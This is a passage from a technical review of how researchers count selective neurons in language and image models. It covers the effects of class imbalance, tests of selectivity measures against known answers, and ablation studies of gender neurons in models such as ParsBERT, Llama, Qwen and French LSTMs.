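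| Kargaran and colleagues | Same number of neurons for each language | 95th percentile | Can be several languages |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Other languages below half of the highest probability | On for over 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in one language | One language, shared features dropped |
| Basirat and colleagues | "Lowest percentile" | Not reported | Strongest category only |

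A neuter count from ParsBERT and a French count from LLaMA-2 are therefore different quantities, even though both come from LAPE.

### Shared cut-offs and quotas

Most of these studies apply the same cut-off to every category and let the counts differ. Kargaran and colleagues instead selected the same number of neurons, ν, for each of eleven programming languages and English. The default LAPE settings had given each language a different number, which they considered hard to interpret, so they set ν to the average, about 400.

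This is a sensible choice for their purpose, which was to switch off each language's neurons and compare the damage, because a quota makes the ablations the same size. Without one, if one language had 2,000 neurons and another 100, performance in the first might drop more simply because the model had lost more neurons.

The drawback of a quota is that it assigns neurons to a language even if the model has none specific to it. In Llama 3.1, switching off a language's neurons mostly harmed that language, but the difference was less clear for C# and Java, which have much in common with other programming languages. In CodeLlama, only English was harmed clearly more than the other languages when its own neurons were switched off. The counts did not show this difference, since C# had as many "specific" neurons as English.

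A quota therefore rules out the kind of claim that Basirat and colleagues make about neuter, because no gender can dominate when each has 30 neurons. The genders can still differ in other ways, for example in which layers their neurons are in, how many of those neurons belong to only one category, and what effect ablating them has.

The score needed to fill the quota also shows differences between categories. In the example with categories A, B and C, filling a quota of 2,275 neurons per category requires a cut-off of 2 for A and B and 3 for C. At a shared cut-off of 3, C had 89 percent of the neurons. With a quota, this difference appears in the cut-offs instead of the counts, so readers can't see it if a study reports only the quota.

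A shared cut-off applies the same standard to every neuron and allows the counts to differ between categories, so it is the right starting point for asking whether one category has more selective neurons. But the risk of error is not the same for every category. If C's wider spread came from having fewer tokens, chance alone would give C about 17 times as many neurons as A at a cut-off of 3.

Unequal counts can also distort later results. Andrylie and colleagues built a language detector that counts how many of each language's features are active in a text and picks the language with the most. They warn that it may favour languages with more features. A quota would remove that advantage, as would dividing each language's count by its total number of features.

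A third option is to give each category its own cut-off, chosen so that shuffled labels produce the same number of selective neurons in every category. If the scores for A, B and C were pure noise, the cut-offs could be 2, 2 and 3, and each category would get about 2,275 neurons, just as with the quota. Unlike with the quota, the researcher fixes these cut-offs before looking at the real labels. If C then has 5,000 neurons and A and B still have about 2,275, the excess can't be due to C's larger sampling error. It could still come from a confound such as script, because shuffling breaks the link between gender and everything else in the text.

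## Tests of selectivity measures where the right answer is known

Shuffling the labels tests a counting procedure against a known answer, because no neuron should be selective for random labels. Researchers have also changed how common a class is, altered its labels, and scored neurons whose category they already knew.

### Changing the balance between classes

The most direct evidence that class balance can determine a count of selective neurons comes from cancer data. Kent, Bagheriye and Kwisthout (2024), in *Neural Population Decoding and Imbalanced Multi-Omic Datasets For Cancer Subtype Diagnosis*, trained spiking networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses, on molecular data from patients tested for breast or kidney cancer. The ratio of positive to negative diagnoses was 0.066 in the breast data and 0.091 in the kidney data. The networks learned without seeing the diagnoses. Kent and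 colleagues then assigned each of a network's 100 output neurons to the class for which it had produced the most spikes.

On the original data, all the output neurons were assigned to the majority class. When the researchers duplicated positive patients' data until the two classes were equal in size, the neurons split almost evenly between the classes. Across the class ratios they tested, the ratio of positive to negative patients correlated with the ratio of positive to negative neurons, at 0.93 for breast cancer and 0.88 for kidney cancer.

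The assignment rule could produce this result even if the neurons did not change, because it adds up a neuron's spikes over all the patients in each class instead of averaging them per patient. Suppose a neuron produces 8 spikes for each positive patient and 4 for each negative one. With 66 positive and 1,000 negative patients, the totals are 528 and 4,000, so the neuron counts as negative. With 1,000 of each, the totals are 8,000 and 4,000, so it counts as positive. In the original breast data, a neuron had to respond more than 15 times as strongly to positive patients as to negative ones to count as positive.

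But Kent and colleagues retrained the network for each class balance, so copying patients also changed what the neurons learned. The experiment can't show how much of the shift came from training and how much from measurement. Training one network and assigning its neurons to classes twice, once by total spikes and once by average spikes per patient, would separate the two effects.

The copied patients added no variety, but the number of neurons for positive patients still rose. The idea that varied categories need more neurons therefore doesn't explain this increase. In this network, at least, a category could gain neurons just by becoming more frequent.

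This can't explain the neuter majority in ParsBERT, because LAPE compares shares of tokens, not totals. If Basirat and colleagues had summed activations instead, the method would have favoured masculine, because a neuron would have had to respond about 2.1 times as strongly to neuter tokens as to masculine ones in Russian PUD to count as neuter.

Kent and colleagues also tested untrained networks. They used a set of patients to assign the neurons to classes, then used those assignments to predict the same patients' diagnoses. With a single patient, the prediction can't be wrong, because every neuron that responds is assigned that patient's class. The inflated accuracy fell as the number of patients grew. A neuron's category is therefore more convincing if it also holds on text that wasn't used to assign it.

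### Deleting and adding labels

The best label for a neuron that responds to all cats and dogs, and to nothing else, is "pet", because "dog" is too specific and "animal" is too general. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked whether each of 18 measures scores the right label higher than labels that are too specific or too general.

The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of a category's labels. The Extra Labels Test adds the label to random inputs until the category has twice as many labels. If the original label was right, the score should fall in both tests. A measure passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 for more than 90 percent of neurons. The tests used real neurons from image and language models, and simulated neurons that matched a category perfectly.

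Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activation as the truth and the label as the prediction, which swaps the usual meanings of precision and recall. With the names used so far, these are some of their results for real neurons:

| Measure | Score falls when half the labels are deleted | Score falls when the labels are doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 46% | 100% |
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
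| Difference in category averages | 60% | 99% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 53% | 100% |
| Average precision | 99% | 96% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Hit rate fails the first test because deleting labels at random doesn't change the share of labeled inputs that activate the neuron. Precision fails the second test because every input that activates the neuron still has the label, no matter how many other inputs also have it.

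Of the measures in the table, only F1 and correlation passed every test. Average precision failed on simulated neurons for a category covering half of the inputs. Doubling such a category labels nearly every input, so even a poor ranking scores close to 1. Three measures not in the table also passed every test: Jaccard similarity, cosine similarity, and average precision with the roles of neuron and label reversed.

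The choice of inputs can also change the result. Some studies save effort by testing a neuron half on the inputs that activate it most strongly and half on random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues did this, correlation passed the doubling test for only 60 percent of neurons.

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database of word meanings, because random deletion might be a poor model of a label that is too specific. Most measures gave similar results. The area under the ROC curve, for example, fell for 54 percent of neurons when they replaced a category with its largest subclass.

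### Rare categories

Most of the failures come from rarity. The next table shows how far the score of a perfect simulated neuron falls when half of its category's labels disappear:

| Measure | Category is 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Difference in category averages | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
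| Area under the ROC curve | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |

After the deletion, the neuron is still on for every labelled input, but the inputs that lost their labels now count as false alarms. If the category is rare, they are a tiny fraction of everything outside it. For a category with prevalence π, the false-alarm rate rises from 0 to π / (2 − π), and the area under the ROC curve falls by half that amount:

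drop = π / (2(2 − π))

At a prevalence of 1 percent, a neuron that responds to exactly twice as many inputs as it should still scores 0.9975.

The Russian genders are not rare in this sense. For neuter in Russian PUD, the drop is 0.06 among gendered tokens and 0.03 among all tokens. The English feminine comes closer to being rare. Its 79 tokens are less than half a percent of the English treebank, so the drop is only about 0.001.

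The weakness matters more for methods that search a large vocabulary for the best description of a neuron. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) combines labels with AND, OR and NOT and chooses the formula with the largest area under the ROC curve. The later tests suggest that when a neuron's category is rare, this score will hardly distinguish the right formula from one that is too narrow.

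They also help explain an older dispute over "object detectors" in image networks. Some researchers had called a unit a detector if more than 75 percent of the 60 images that activated it most belonged to one class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* compared that criterion with several others on about 5,200 units of the image classifier AlexNet, using the 721,536 images it had classified correctly, or about 720 per class. A unit could therefore qualify with 46 images, or 6 percent of an average class. The criterion measures precision, which does not account for the other 94 percent, and the doubling test reveals the same weakness.

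Failing the Missing Labels Test can be an advantage when the labels are incomplete. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) generate new images of a concept and compare a neuron's activation on them with its activation on ordinary images, some of which also show the concept but aren't labeled with it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a measure insensitive to missing labels suits such data.

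Treebanks also have missing labels, but the labels are not missing at random. Galician PUD omits the gender of nearly all adjectives. A neuron that responds only to feminine adjectives would seem almost useless for detecting feminine gender in this treebank, even by hit rate, because nearly all the tokens it responds to lack a gender label.

### LAPE under the same tests

Oikarinen and colleagues did not include LAPE, but its formula is simple enough to run both tests by hand. If tokens are divided into one category and everything else, a neuron that is on for every token in the first group and none in the second has activation probabilities of 1 and 0. Its LAPE is therefore 0, the best possible score.

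Doubling the labels lowers the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the second at 0. LAPE stays at 0, so it fails the Extra Labels Test at every prevalence. An activation floor above 0.5 would remove the neuron and so catch the error, but a floor of 0.10 would not.

Deleting half of the labels leaves the first probability at 1 and raises the second to π / (2 − π). LAPE then equals the entropy of a split between π/2 and 1 − π/2. It rises to 0.20, out of a maximum of 0.69, for a category that makes up 10 percent of tokens, to 0.03 for 1 percent and to 0.004 for 0.1 percent. LAPE is therefore more sensitive to missing labels than the area under the ROC curve, but it also barely changes when the category is very rare.

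The label "neuter neuron" is too specific for a neuron that responds to all Russian words. LAPE registers this error at neuter's prevalence, though the neuron could still pass a lenient cut-off. If the neuron responds only to *bylo* (was) or only to *èto* (this), the label is too general, and LAPE doesn't register that error at all.

Basirat and colleagues' explanation based on varied meaning depends on this second property. With a low enough floor, the neuter count would partly reflect how many recognisable parts the category has, and those parts could be individual pronouns or common word forms rather than kinds of meaning.

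### Neurons with a known category

Each neuron in the final layer of an image classifier stands for one class by design. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons, and others with known categories, for a second comparison. They scored every neuron-label pair, ranked all the pairs together and checked whether the correct ones came first. A perfect measure would get 1, and random guessing would get about 0.

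Correlation had the highest average score, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), F1 (0.81), hit rate (0.80), area under the ROC curve (0.76), difference in category averages (0.70), average precision (0.69) and precision (0.67). Oikarinen and colleagues caution that final-layer neurons may differ from those in earlier layers, which most researchers want to understand.

Cosine similarity is sensitive to adding a constant to a neuron's activations, a flaw that also matters for LAPE. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of some neurons trained to recognise bird features, the cosine similarity score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while none of the other measures changed. They argue that a neuron's average activation doesn't matter in itself, because the next layer can cancel it out.

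LAPE would have the same problem with the output dimensions of ParsBERT, since it counts how often a value is above zero. A dimension that varies between −0.5 and 0.5 might be above zero mainly for neuter words. If we add 1 to all its values, it is above zero for every token and has the worst possible LAPE, although it carries the same information. The gender count could therefore be missing some of ParsBERT's most informative dimensions.

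Correlation avoids this problem and won the comparison, so it might look like the obvious choice for counting. It is a good choice for finding the best label for a neuron. Comparing categories is another matter, as its formula for a labelled category shows:

correlation = (μ_in − μ_rest) × √(π(1 − π)) / σ

Here μ_in and μ_rest are the neuron's average activations inside and outside the category, and σ is the standard deviation of its activations. The factor √(π(1 − π)) shrinks as the category gets rarer. A neuron with a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent has a correlation of 0.41 with a category as common as the Russian masculine, 0.40 with one as common as the feminine, 0.37 with one as common as the neuter, and 0.21 with one that has a prevalence of 5 percent. With a cut-off of 0.38, neurons with these rates would count as selective for masculine and feminine but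 not for neuter.

Correlation and F1 pass the tests because they penalise false alarms more heavily when a category is rare, but this also makes their scores hard to compare between categories. Scores from the area under the ROC curve are easier to compare between categories, but this measure does worse on the tests. A researcher can use it on a balanced subsample to compare genders, and then use correlation to check whether "neuter" is the right name for the neurons identified as neuter.

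### Rankings, interventions and agreement

Most neurons in a language model have no known category, so a ranking of them must be checked some other way. Probe accuracy is a poor check, as Antverg and Belinkov showed by pairing probes with different neuron rankings. They traced many of the odd results to a probe that had memorised which label went with which word.

They then tried changing the neurons' values. If a set of neurons encodes gender, moving their values from the masculine average towards the feminine one should change a word's gender but not the word itself. They did this for Spanish in layer 2 of multilingual BERT, using the top 50 neurons from their own ranking. The model predicted the right word in the wrong gender in 37 percent of cases and made errors in 49 percent overall. Rankings from the two probes reached 29 percent with 50 neurons and 25 percent with 80.

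So the simplest ranking found neurons that the model can use for gender. But the changes to these neurons were up to eight times the difference between the averages, and may have pushed them well outside their normal range. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors only 1 percent of the time and never changed the gender. A weak effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that neurons are unrelated to gender.

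With three genders, their score is always twice the gap between a neuron's highest and lowest averages, so the middle average doesn't affect the ranking. The Spanish experiment doesn't show whether more neurons favour masculine or feminine.

Antverg and Belinkov also found that the ranking method of Dalvi and colleagues took the same number of neurons from each label at every stage. If label A has ten important neurons and label B has two, the first ten places go to five neurons for each label, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. Counts of neurons per label near the top of such a ranking would be equal whatever the network had learned. Antverg and Belinkov instead ranked neurons by their average weight over all labels.

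Two years later, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* tried using agreement between methods in place of a known answer. It compared six methods on three language models and treated neurons chosen by several methods as more trustworthy. Antverg and Belinkov's ranking agreed most with the others overall.

The main result, that the methods share more than 60 percent of their top neurons, applies only to the closest pairs. In BERT's first layer, Antverg and Belinkov's ranking overlapped by 66 percent with that of Dalvi and colleagues, which means about 40 shared neurons for two lists of 50. No method's average overlap with the others exceeded 27 percent, or about 21 neurons out of 50, though this is still far more than the 2 percent for random lists.

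Agreement can also come from a shared bias. The paper warns that similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote a better one, and it recommends including methods with different theoretical bases. That helps only if the bias comes from the methods, and all six used the same labels on the same text. If most neuter tokens in a sample were Russian, six very different methods could all select neurons for Russian and misidentify them as neuter neurons. Repeating the comparison on German text would be a better check for this than adding a seventh method.

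Class imbalance is a less likely source of the agreement in this study, because the methods that trained a classifier used equal numbers of examples with and without each label. The researchers also dropped labels with fewer than 200 examples, so the study didn't test how well the methods agree on rarer labels.

### Counts across categories

Most of these tests examine one label at a time or a property as a whole. The agreement study selected the same number of neurons for every label, and Oikarinen and colleagues scored pairs of neurons and labels. Kent and colleagues counted neurons by class, but the correct count for each class is unknown.

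The final layer of a classifier could be used to test counting, because each class has exactly one neuron there. A researcher could make some classes ten times as common as others in the test images, apply the same cut-off to every class and check whether each still gets one neuron. For gender, the researcher could add 100 artificial neurons per category to ParsBERT's 9,216, all with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the procedure then found 90 of the artificial neuter neurons and 40 of the masculine ones, it would be favouring neuter by a known amount.

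## Gender neurons under balanced sentences and ablation

Adding artificial neurons to ParsBERT would test the counting procedure, but not whether the real neurons in a count affect the model's output. Testing that requires changing those neurons and seeing how the output changes. Several groups have done this for gender, and one of them also used the same number of sentences for each gender.

Most of these experiments use English, whose nouns have no grammatical gender, so "gender" means something different in them. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning ("woman"), from stereotypical gender, which is only an association ("nurse" with "she"). Neither resembles the Russian neuter, a class of nouns that includes the word for "letter". Gender-neutral wording, such as "they" or "firefighter", refers to people, so a neuron that responds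 to it is not a neuter neuron.

### Equal numbers of sentences

You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, searched for feminine, masculine and neutral neurons in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used two collections of English sentences:

| | InclusiveGender | GCGender |
|---|---|---|
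| Training sentences per gender | 6,880 | 1,114 |
| Average length in tokens | 19 | 12 |
| Typical content | Job titles and roles, with pronouns | People with stereotypically masculine or feminine traits |
| Source of neutral sentences | GPT-4o, from a list of terms | Llama 3.3 70B, rewriting gendered sentences |

Two annotators checked 200 sentences from each collection, and each judged that more than 95 percent matched their gender label.

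Each gender label applies to a whole sentence, so in "The ad-woman said she reviewed her presentation", every token counts as feminine, including "the" and "presentation". The data therefore resemble Tang and colleagues' language samples more than a treebank.

To score a neuron for one gender, You and colleagues compare its activations in that gender's sentences with those in the other two genders' sentences. They combine three measures:

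effect size = (μ_g − μ_rest) / √((σ²_g + σ²_rest) / 2)

log-odds difference = log(p_g / (1 − p_g)) − log(p_rest / (1 − p_rest))

relative difference = (μ_g − μ_rest) / (|μ_rest| + ε)

Here μ is the neuron's average activation, σ² its variance and p its activation probability, for gender g or for the rest. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The method assigns a neuron to the gender for which its combined score is highest, if it also has an effect size of at least 0.5, a log-odds difference of at least 0.7 and an activation probability of at least 8 percent. A log-odds difference of 0.7 means roughly double the odds, so a neuron that is active on 10 percent of tokens in the other sentences must be active on at least 18 percent in its own gender's sentences.

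With equal numbers of sentences per gender, no gender gains an advantage from being common or rare. Another weakness of the relative difference is that it becomes very large when the average for the rest is close to zero. Ignoring ε, a neuron that averages 0.002 for one gender and 0.0001 for the rest scores 19, while one with averages of 1.0 and 0.5 scores only 1.

### A feminine majority on one dataset

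On InclusiveGender, the selected neurons in both Llama and Qwen were concentrated in the first few layers. On GCGender, Llama had very few gender neurons. Their published shares across four groups of layers (41.1, 5.5, 11.0 and 42.5 percent) are consistent with a total of 73 neurons or a multiple of 73. Qwen's feminine set on GCGender was much larger than its masculine or neutral set.

Unequal sentence counts can't explain Qwen's excess of feminine neurons. You et al. suggest that the model relies on more dedicated neurons to produce feminine forms. But they describe this excess only for GCGender, and Qwen's weights were the same for both datasets. The excess therefore reflects how Qwen responds to GCGender's sentences, not a fixed property of the network.

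They also note that smaller training sets seem to produce noisier neurons. However, random sampling error probably didn't cause the feminine excess, because it would affect three equally large samples about equally. GCGender also has about 13,000 training tokens per gender, so chance alone would typically shift an average by only about 0.01 standard deviations. Even if only a tenth of the tokens provided independent evidence, the shift would be about 0.03, far below the required 0.5.

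A difference in wording is more plausible, because equal numbers of sentences need not contain equal numbers of gendered words. A neuron that is on for every feminine word and nothing else must be on for at least one token in nine to reach an effect size of 0.5. In 12-token sentences, an average of one and a half feminine words per sentence is enough, but one is too few. If GCGender's feminine sentences contained slightly more gendered words than its masculine ones, a perfect feminine detector could reach 0.5 while an equally good masculine detector fell short. You and colleagues don't report the number of gendered words per sentence.

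Overlap between masculine and neutral wording could have the same effect. Suppose one neuron is on for 30 percent of feminine tokens and 10 percent of the others. Its log-odds difference for feminine is 1.35, so it passes. Another neuron is on for 30 percent of both masculine and neutral tokens and 10 percent of feminine ones. Its log-odds difference for masculine against the other two genders pooled is only 0.54, so it fails. If Qwen processed masculine and neutral sentences similarly, feminine would have the most selective neurons even if just as many neurons were on more often for the other two genders than for feminine.

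Repeating the ParsBERT count on different sentences could therefore be as informative as balancing its labels.

### Switching off the other genders' neurons

You et al. then asked each model to rewrite sentences in a particular gender. They switched off the neurons they had found for the other two genders during each rewrite, and counted words from lists of masculine, feminine and neutral terms. If the neurons were relevant, the requested gender's share of the words should stay the same or rise, and the other two shares should fall.

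The published changes do not always match the shares printed beside them. When the changes are recalculated from the shares, their method meets this standard in seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and requested gender: all four feminine combinations, two masculine ones and one neutral one. LAPE, which they tested for comparison, meets it in none. One mismatch reverses a result. When Llama produced masculine rewrites for InclusiveGender, the feminine share rose from 0.89 to 1.54 percent, but the study reports a fall of 0.65 points.

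The effects were also small. These are Qwen's results on InclusiveGender, with the number of words of the requested gender per rewrite and their share of all words:

| Requested gender | No neurons off | Other genders' neurons off (exclusivity score) | Other genders' neurons off (LAPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 2.10 (7.98%) | 2.18 (8.15%) | 1.75 (3.98%) |
| Masculine | 1.70 (5.91%) | 1.70 (5.93%) | 1.69 (3.88%) |
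| Neutral | 2.08 (14.19%) | 2.08 (14.42%) | 2.15 (20.00%) |

With the exclusivity score, there was one extra feminine word in about 12 rewrites. The numbers of masculine and neutral words did not change.

The apparently large LAPE effects mostly reflect changes in output length. With the LAPE neurons off, masculine rewrites grew from about 29 words to 44 but contained as many masculine words as before, so the masculine share fell by two points. Neutral rewrites became shorter, which raised their share. The neurons that LAPE selected clearly affect Qwen's writing, but these figures are weak evidence on whether they affect gender.

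The experiment includes one direct check on Qwen's large set of feminine neurons. For masculine rewrites of GCGender, You and colleagues switched off the feminine and neutral neurons. Feminine words went from 0.21 to 0.22 per rewrite. There were few feminine words to remove, so this is a weak test. A more informative test would be to switch off each gender's neurons while asking for a rewrite in that gender.

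Human ratings are better evidence that the method has an effect. Two annotators, who did not know which rewrites came from the altered model, judged whether each one expressed the requested gender. With the altered model, approval rose from 85.4 to 99.0 percent for one annotator and from 86.9 to 94.4 percent for the other. In one example, "The police said she would take care of her duties" became "The policewoman said she would handle her duties herself". One annotator also thought that the altered model preserved the original meaning less often, in 85.9 percent of cases instead of 93.4. I would give these ratings more weight if the study had also switched off an equal number of random neurons, since that would show how much of the improvement depends on gender neurons.

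An appendix reports tests of other minimums for effect size, log-odds difference and activation probability, for feminine rewrites on GCGender. Only the chosen combination increased feminine words while reducing the other two kinds. You and your colleagues call it optimal, but the result looks a lot like noise. Raising the minimum activation probability from 8 to 10 percent changed a 0.07-point gain in feminine words to a 0.10-point loss. If each kind of word rose or fell at random, one combination in eight would show the desired pattern, or about two of the 14 tested. The appendix also doesn't report how many neurons each gender had under the other combinations, so readers can't tell from it whether Qwen's feminine majority depends on the minimums.

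### Neurons shared by facts and stereotypes

Veloso and Schütze found much larger effects by selecting neurons with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. Their prompts asked for a person's gender where only a stereotype suggests an answer, as with a "nurturing person". They set the most influential feed-forward neurons to zero, then tested the models on stereotypical prompts and on factual ones such as "The woman is nice, isn't …".

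The table shows how often each model preferred the expected gender:

| Model | Prompts | No neurons off | 10 off | 50 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stereotypical | 78.8% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 100% | 98.9% | 89.6% |
| Olmo 7B | Stereotypical | 77.5% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Olmo 7B | Factual | 98.9% | 97.3% | 93.4% |

Switching off "bias neurons" therefore also made the models worse at prompts where gender is a matter of fact. If a benchmark had measured only stereotypes, the ablation would have looked like an improvement. With 50 neurons off, Llama gave a neutral answer to 30 percent of the stereotypical prompts, up from none, so much of the change was a shift from gendered to neutral answers.

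An appendix to *GKnow* reports the control missing from the rewriting experiment. Switching off random neurons had no significant effect. Switching off neurons that appeared only in the stereotypical set had some effect, but not enough to change the models' final answers. A counting rule that excluded every neuron shared between facts and stereotypes would discard the ones that seem to matter most.

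Some neurons also distinguish the two genders in both directions. Veloso and Schütze compared neurons' output weights with the model's vocabulary to see which words each neuron makes more or less likely. One neuron in Olmo's last layer favours words such as "spokesman" and "Brothers" when its value is positive, and has "she", "her" and "woman" at the negative end of its scale. Calling it masculine or feminine would mean choosing a sign, and a count based on values above zero automatically chooses the positive one.

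The study shows that small groups of neurons can affect gendered answers in English. It doesn't report how many influential neurons belong to each gender, so it doesn't show that one gender has more.

### Gender units in French

Grammatical gender gives a clearer test because French grammar determines which form is correct. In *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022) tested long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time and carries information forward in its units. They trained the networks on French text to predict the next word, then built test sentences such as *la robe que j'aime beaucoup est bleue* ("the dress that I like a lot is blue"). A network succeeded if it gave the feminine *bleue* a higher probability than the masculine *bleu*.

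The researchers built sentences from 40 nouns, 15 adjectives or participles, and 30 genderless intervening phrases of up to 11 words. This removes many of the vocabulary differences that complicate analysis of PUD. They also compared singular nouns, whose articles *le* and *la* reveal the gender, with plural nouns, whose article *les* does not.

On short sentences, the models chose the right adjective 98 percent of the time in the singular and 99 percent in the plural. Accuracy fell to 91 percent in the singular and 86 percent in the plural when a noun of the other gender but the same number came between the subject and the adjective, as in "the dress with the bag is blue". The articles probably helped the models, so a neuron that seems to track a noun's gender could partly be tracking the article *la*.

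In a later study, *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight networks from different random starting points and switched off each network's 1,300 units one at a time. In each network, they found between one and five units whose removal significantly reduced agreement accuracy, by more than 40 percent in some sentences with a distracting noun.

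One network had a unit that mattered for gender agreement with plural nouns, another that mattered for both singular and plural, and a third that kept track of sentence structure. Other networks divided the work differently:

| Network | Units for singular nouns only | Units for plural nouns only | Units for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| M528 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M1571 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M704 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M220 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
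| M73 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These five networks had the same design and training text, but some had one gender unit and others had two. A count from a single network, such as ParsBERT, can therefore depend partly on its random starting point.

Removing gender units disrupted feminine agreement far more than masculine agreement, but some of the critical units responded more strongly to default forms such as masculine nouns. A count based on activation could label such a unit masculine even if it matters mainly for producing feminine forms. The reverse could also happen, and counts alone would not reveal either error.

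The way a researcher switches off a unit can contribute to this asymmetry. Suppose a unit has a value of 1 after feminine nouns and 0 after masculine ones. Setting it to 0 removes the feminine signal and leaves the masculine one unchanged, while setting it to 1 would make masculine nouns look feminine. The unit distinguishes the two genders, but setting it to 0 makes it look as though only feminine agreement depends on it. Replacing the unit's value with its average for each gender in turn would show whether masculine agreement depends on it too.

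### Masculine as the default

Sukumaran and colleagues explain this differently, proposing that the networks treat masculine as the default and need a specific signal only for feminine. They take the idea from *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019), which studied an English LSTM.

Jumelet and colleagues split the model's score for a possible next word into contributions from different sources, including a chosen word or phrase earlier in the sentence and the model's intercepts, which are learned constants added to its calculations whatever the input. If the score for a singular verb comes mostly from the intercepts, the model would favour that verb even without evidence from the subject.

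For number, plural verbs depended strongly on a plural subject, while singular verbs depended much less on a singular one. The gender experiment used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she", with 500 for each combination of genders. Information from gendered words mattered mainly for feminine pronouns, while the preference for masculine ones was largely built into the weights.

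A default like this could produce a real asymmetry in the counts of selective neurons. If the constants already encode masculine as the default, the network may need neurons to signal feminine but few or none to signal masculine. This could explain the feminine majority in Qwen, although You and colleagues did not test for it. Balancing the sentences would not and should not remove such a majority, because it would reflect a real difference in how the network treats the genders.

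The French ablations support the idea that feminine agreement depends on a few specific units, but they are weaker evidence about why masculine agreement survives. Its signal could be in the constants, or many units could carry it, so removing one makes little difference. Sukumaran and colleagues mention both possibilities. Removing groups of units together could help distinguish the two explanations.

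I don't think a default gender explains why most of ParsBERT's gender neurons are neuter neurons. If neuter were the default, as it may be in Russian grammar, it should need fewer dedicated neurons. If masculine were the default, feminine and neuter should both need neurons, but this wouldn't explain why neuter has many more than feminine. ParsBERT was also trained only on Persian, which has no gender agreement from which the model could learn a default.

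### Uneven training text

A default could come from training text in which one gender is more common. Conti and Wisniewski (2023), in *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, tested this by generating simplified French from a set of rules. They trained 20 small transformer models on each of five versions of the text. The share of noun phrases that were feminine ranged from 50 percent down to 10 percent across the versions, and the rest were masculine.

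They then used a probe to predict the gender of nouns that the model had seen only in contexts that did not reveal it, such as after *chaque* ("each"). They summarised the guesses with this formula:

degree of bias = 2 × (predictions of the majority gender / all predictions) − 1

A value of 0 means the guesses split evenly, and a value of 0.4 means that 70 percent went to the majority gender. If models simply learned to guess the more common gender, the value should rise as feminine becomes rarer.

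It did not rise noticeably. Models trained on the same version differed widely, some leaning towards the majority gender and others towards the minority. Many leaned one way even after training on equal shares. Frequency did affect individual words, however. When a noun that can take either gender had appeared in feminine contexts 75 percent of the time, the probe classified it as feminine in 61 percent of ambiguous contexts.

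This weakens the claim that frequency alone creates a masculine default, but it doesn't show that natural French has no such effect. The artificial language concentrated on noun phrases and left out much of what makes masculine a default in real French, such as masculine plurals for mixed groups. Conti and Wisniewski also measured a probe's guesses, not neurons, so their results can't show whether the number of selective neurons followed the gender balance. Even so, the models varied so widely that it is risky to explain any one network's asymmetry by its training frequencies.

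Theoretical work supports a link between how often features appear in training and how neurons specialise. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to give related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones. In their model, each input is a mixture of features plus noise, and some features are rarer than others. Neurons learn the rare features more slowly and end up with smaller weights for them.

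Imbalance also makes neurons more likely to respond to mixtures. For a network with m neurons and d features, the theory guarantees that the number of neurons devoted to any one feature is at least of the order:

m × d^(−(ε_max / ε_min)²)

Here ε_max and ε_min are the frequencies of the most and least common features. If all features are equally common, the expression is m/d. If the most common feature is twice as frequent as the least common, the expression falls to m/d⁴. With 10 features and a million neurons, it drops from 100,000 to 100, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants.

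The expression gives a minimum number of specialised neurons, and the actual number could be much higher, so these numbers don't predict selective counts. The minimum is also the same for every feature in the network, common or rare, so it doesn't establish that the rarest feature has the fewest neurons. Liao and colleagues do conclude that imbalance reduces the number of neurons that capture rare features, which is plausible given the smaller weights. But they analyse a simplified network with one attention layer, and their main experiments measure image classification accuracy instead of counting neurons by category.

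Where the theory suggests a direction, rare features should be at a disadvantage. The language counts in BLOOM mostly showed the opposite, with far more selective neurons for Indonesian than for English. The two results are compatible because a language involves many features and BLOOM learned by predicting words. Together, they show why a researcher can't infer the balance of a network's training data from its counts of selective neurons alone.

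### Networks with few selective neurons

A network may also distinguish categories well without many selective neurons. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training objective of image classifiers that penalized or rewarded the average selectivity of the network's units. A single setting let them lower or raise selectivity during training.

In a network trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2 percent. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 percent. Raising selectivity above its usual level made all the networks perform worse.

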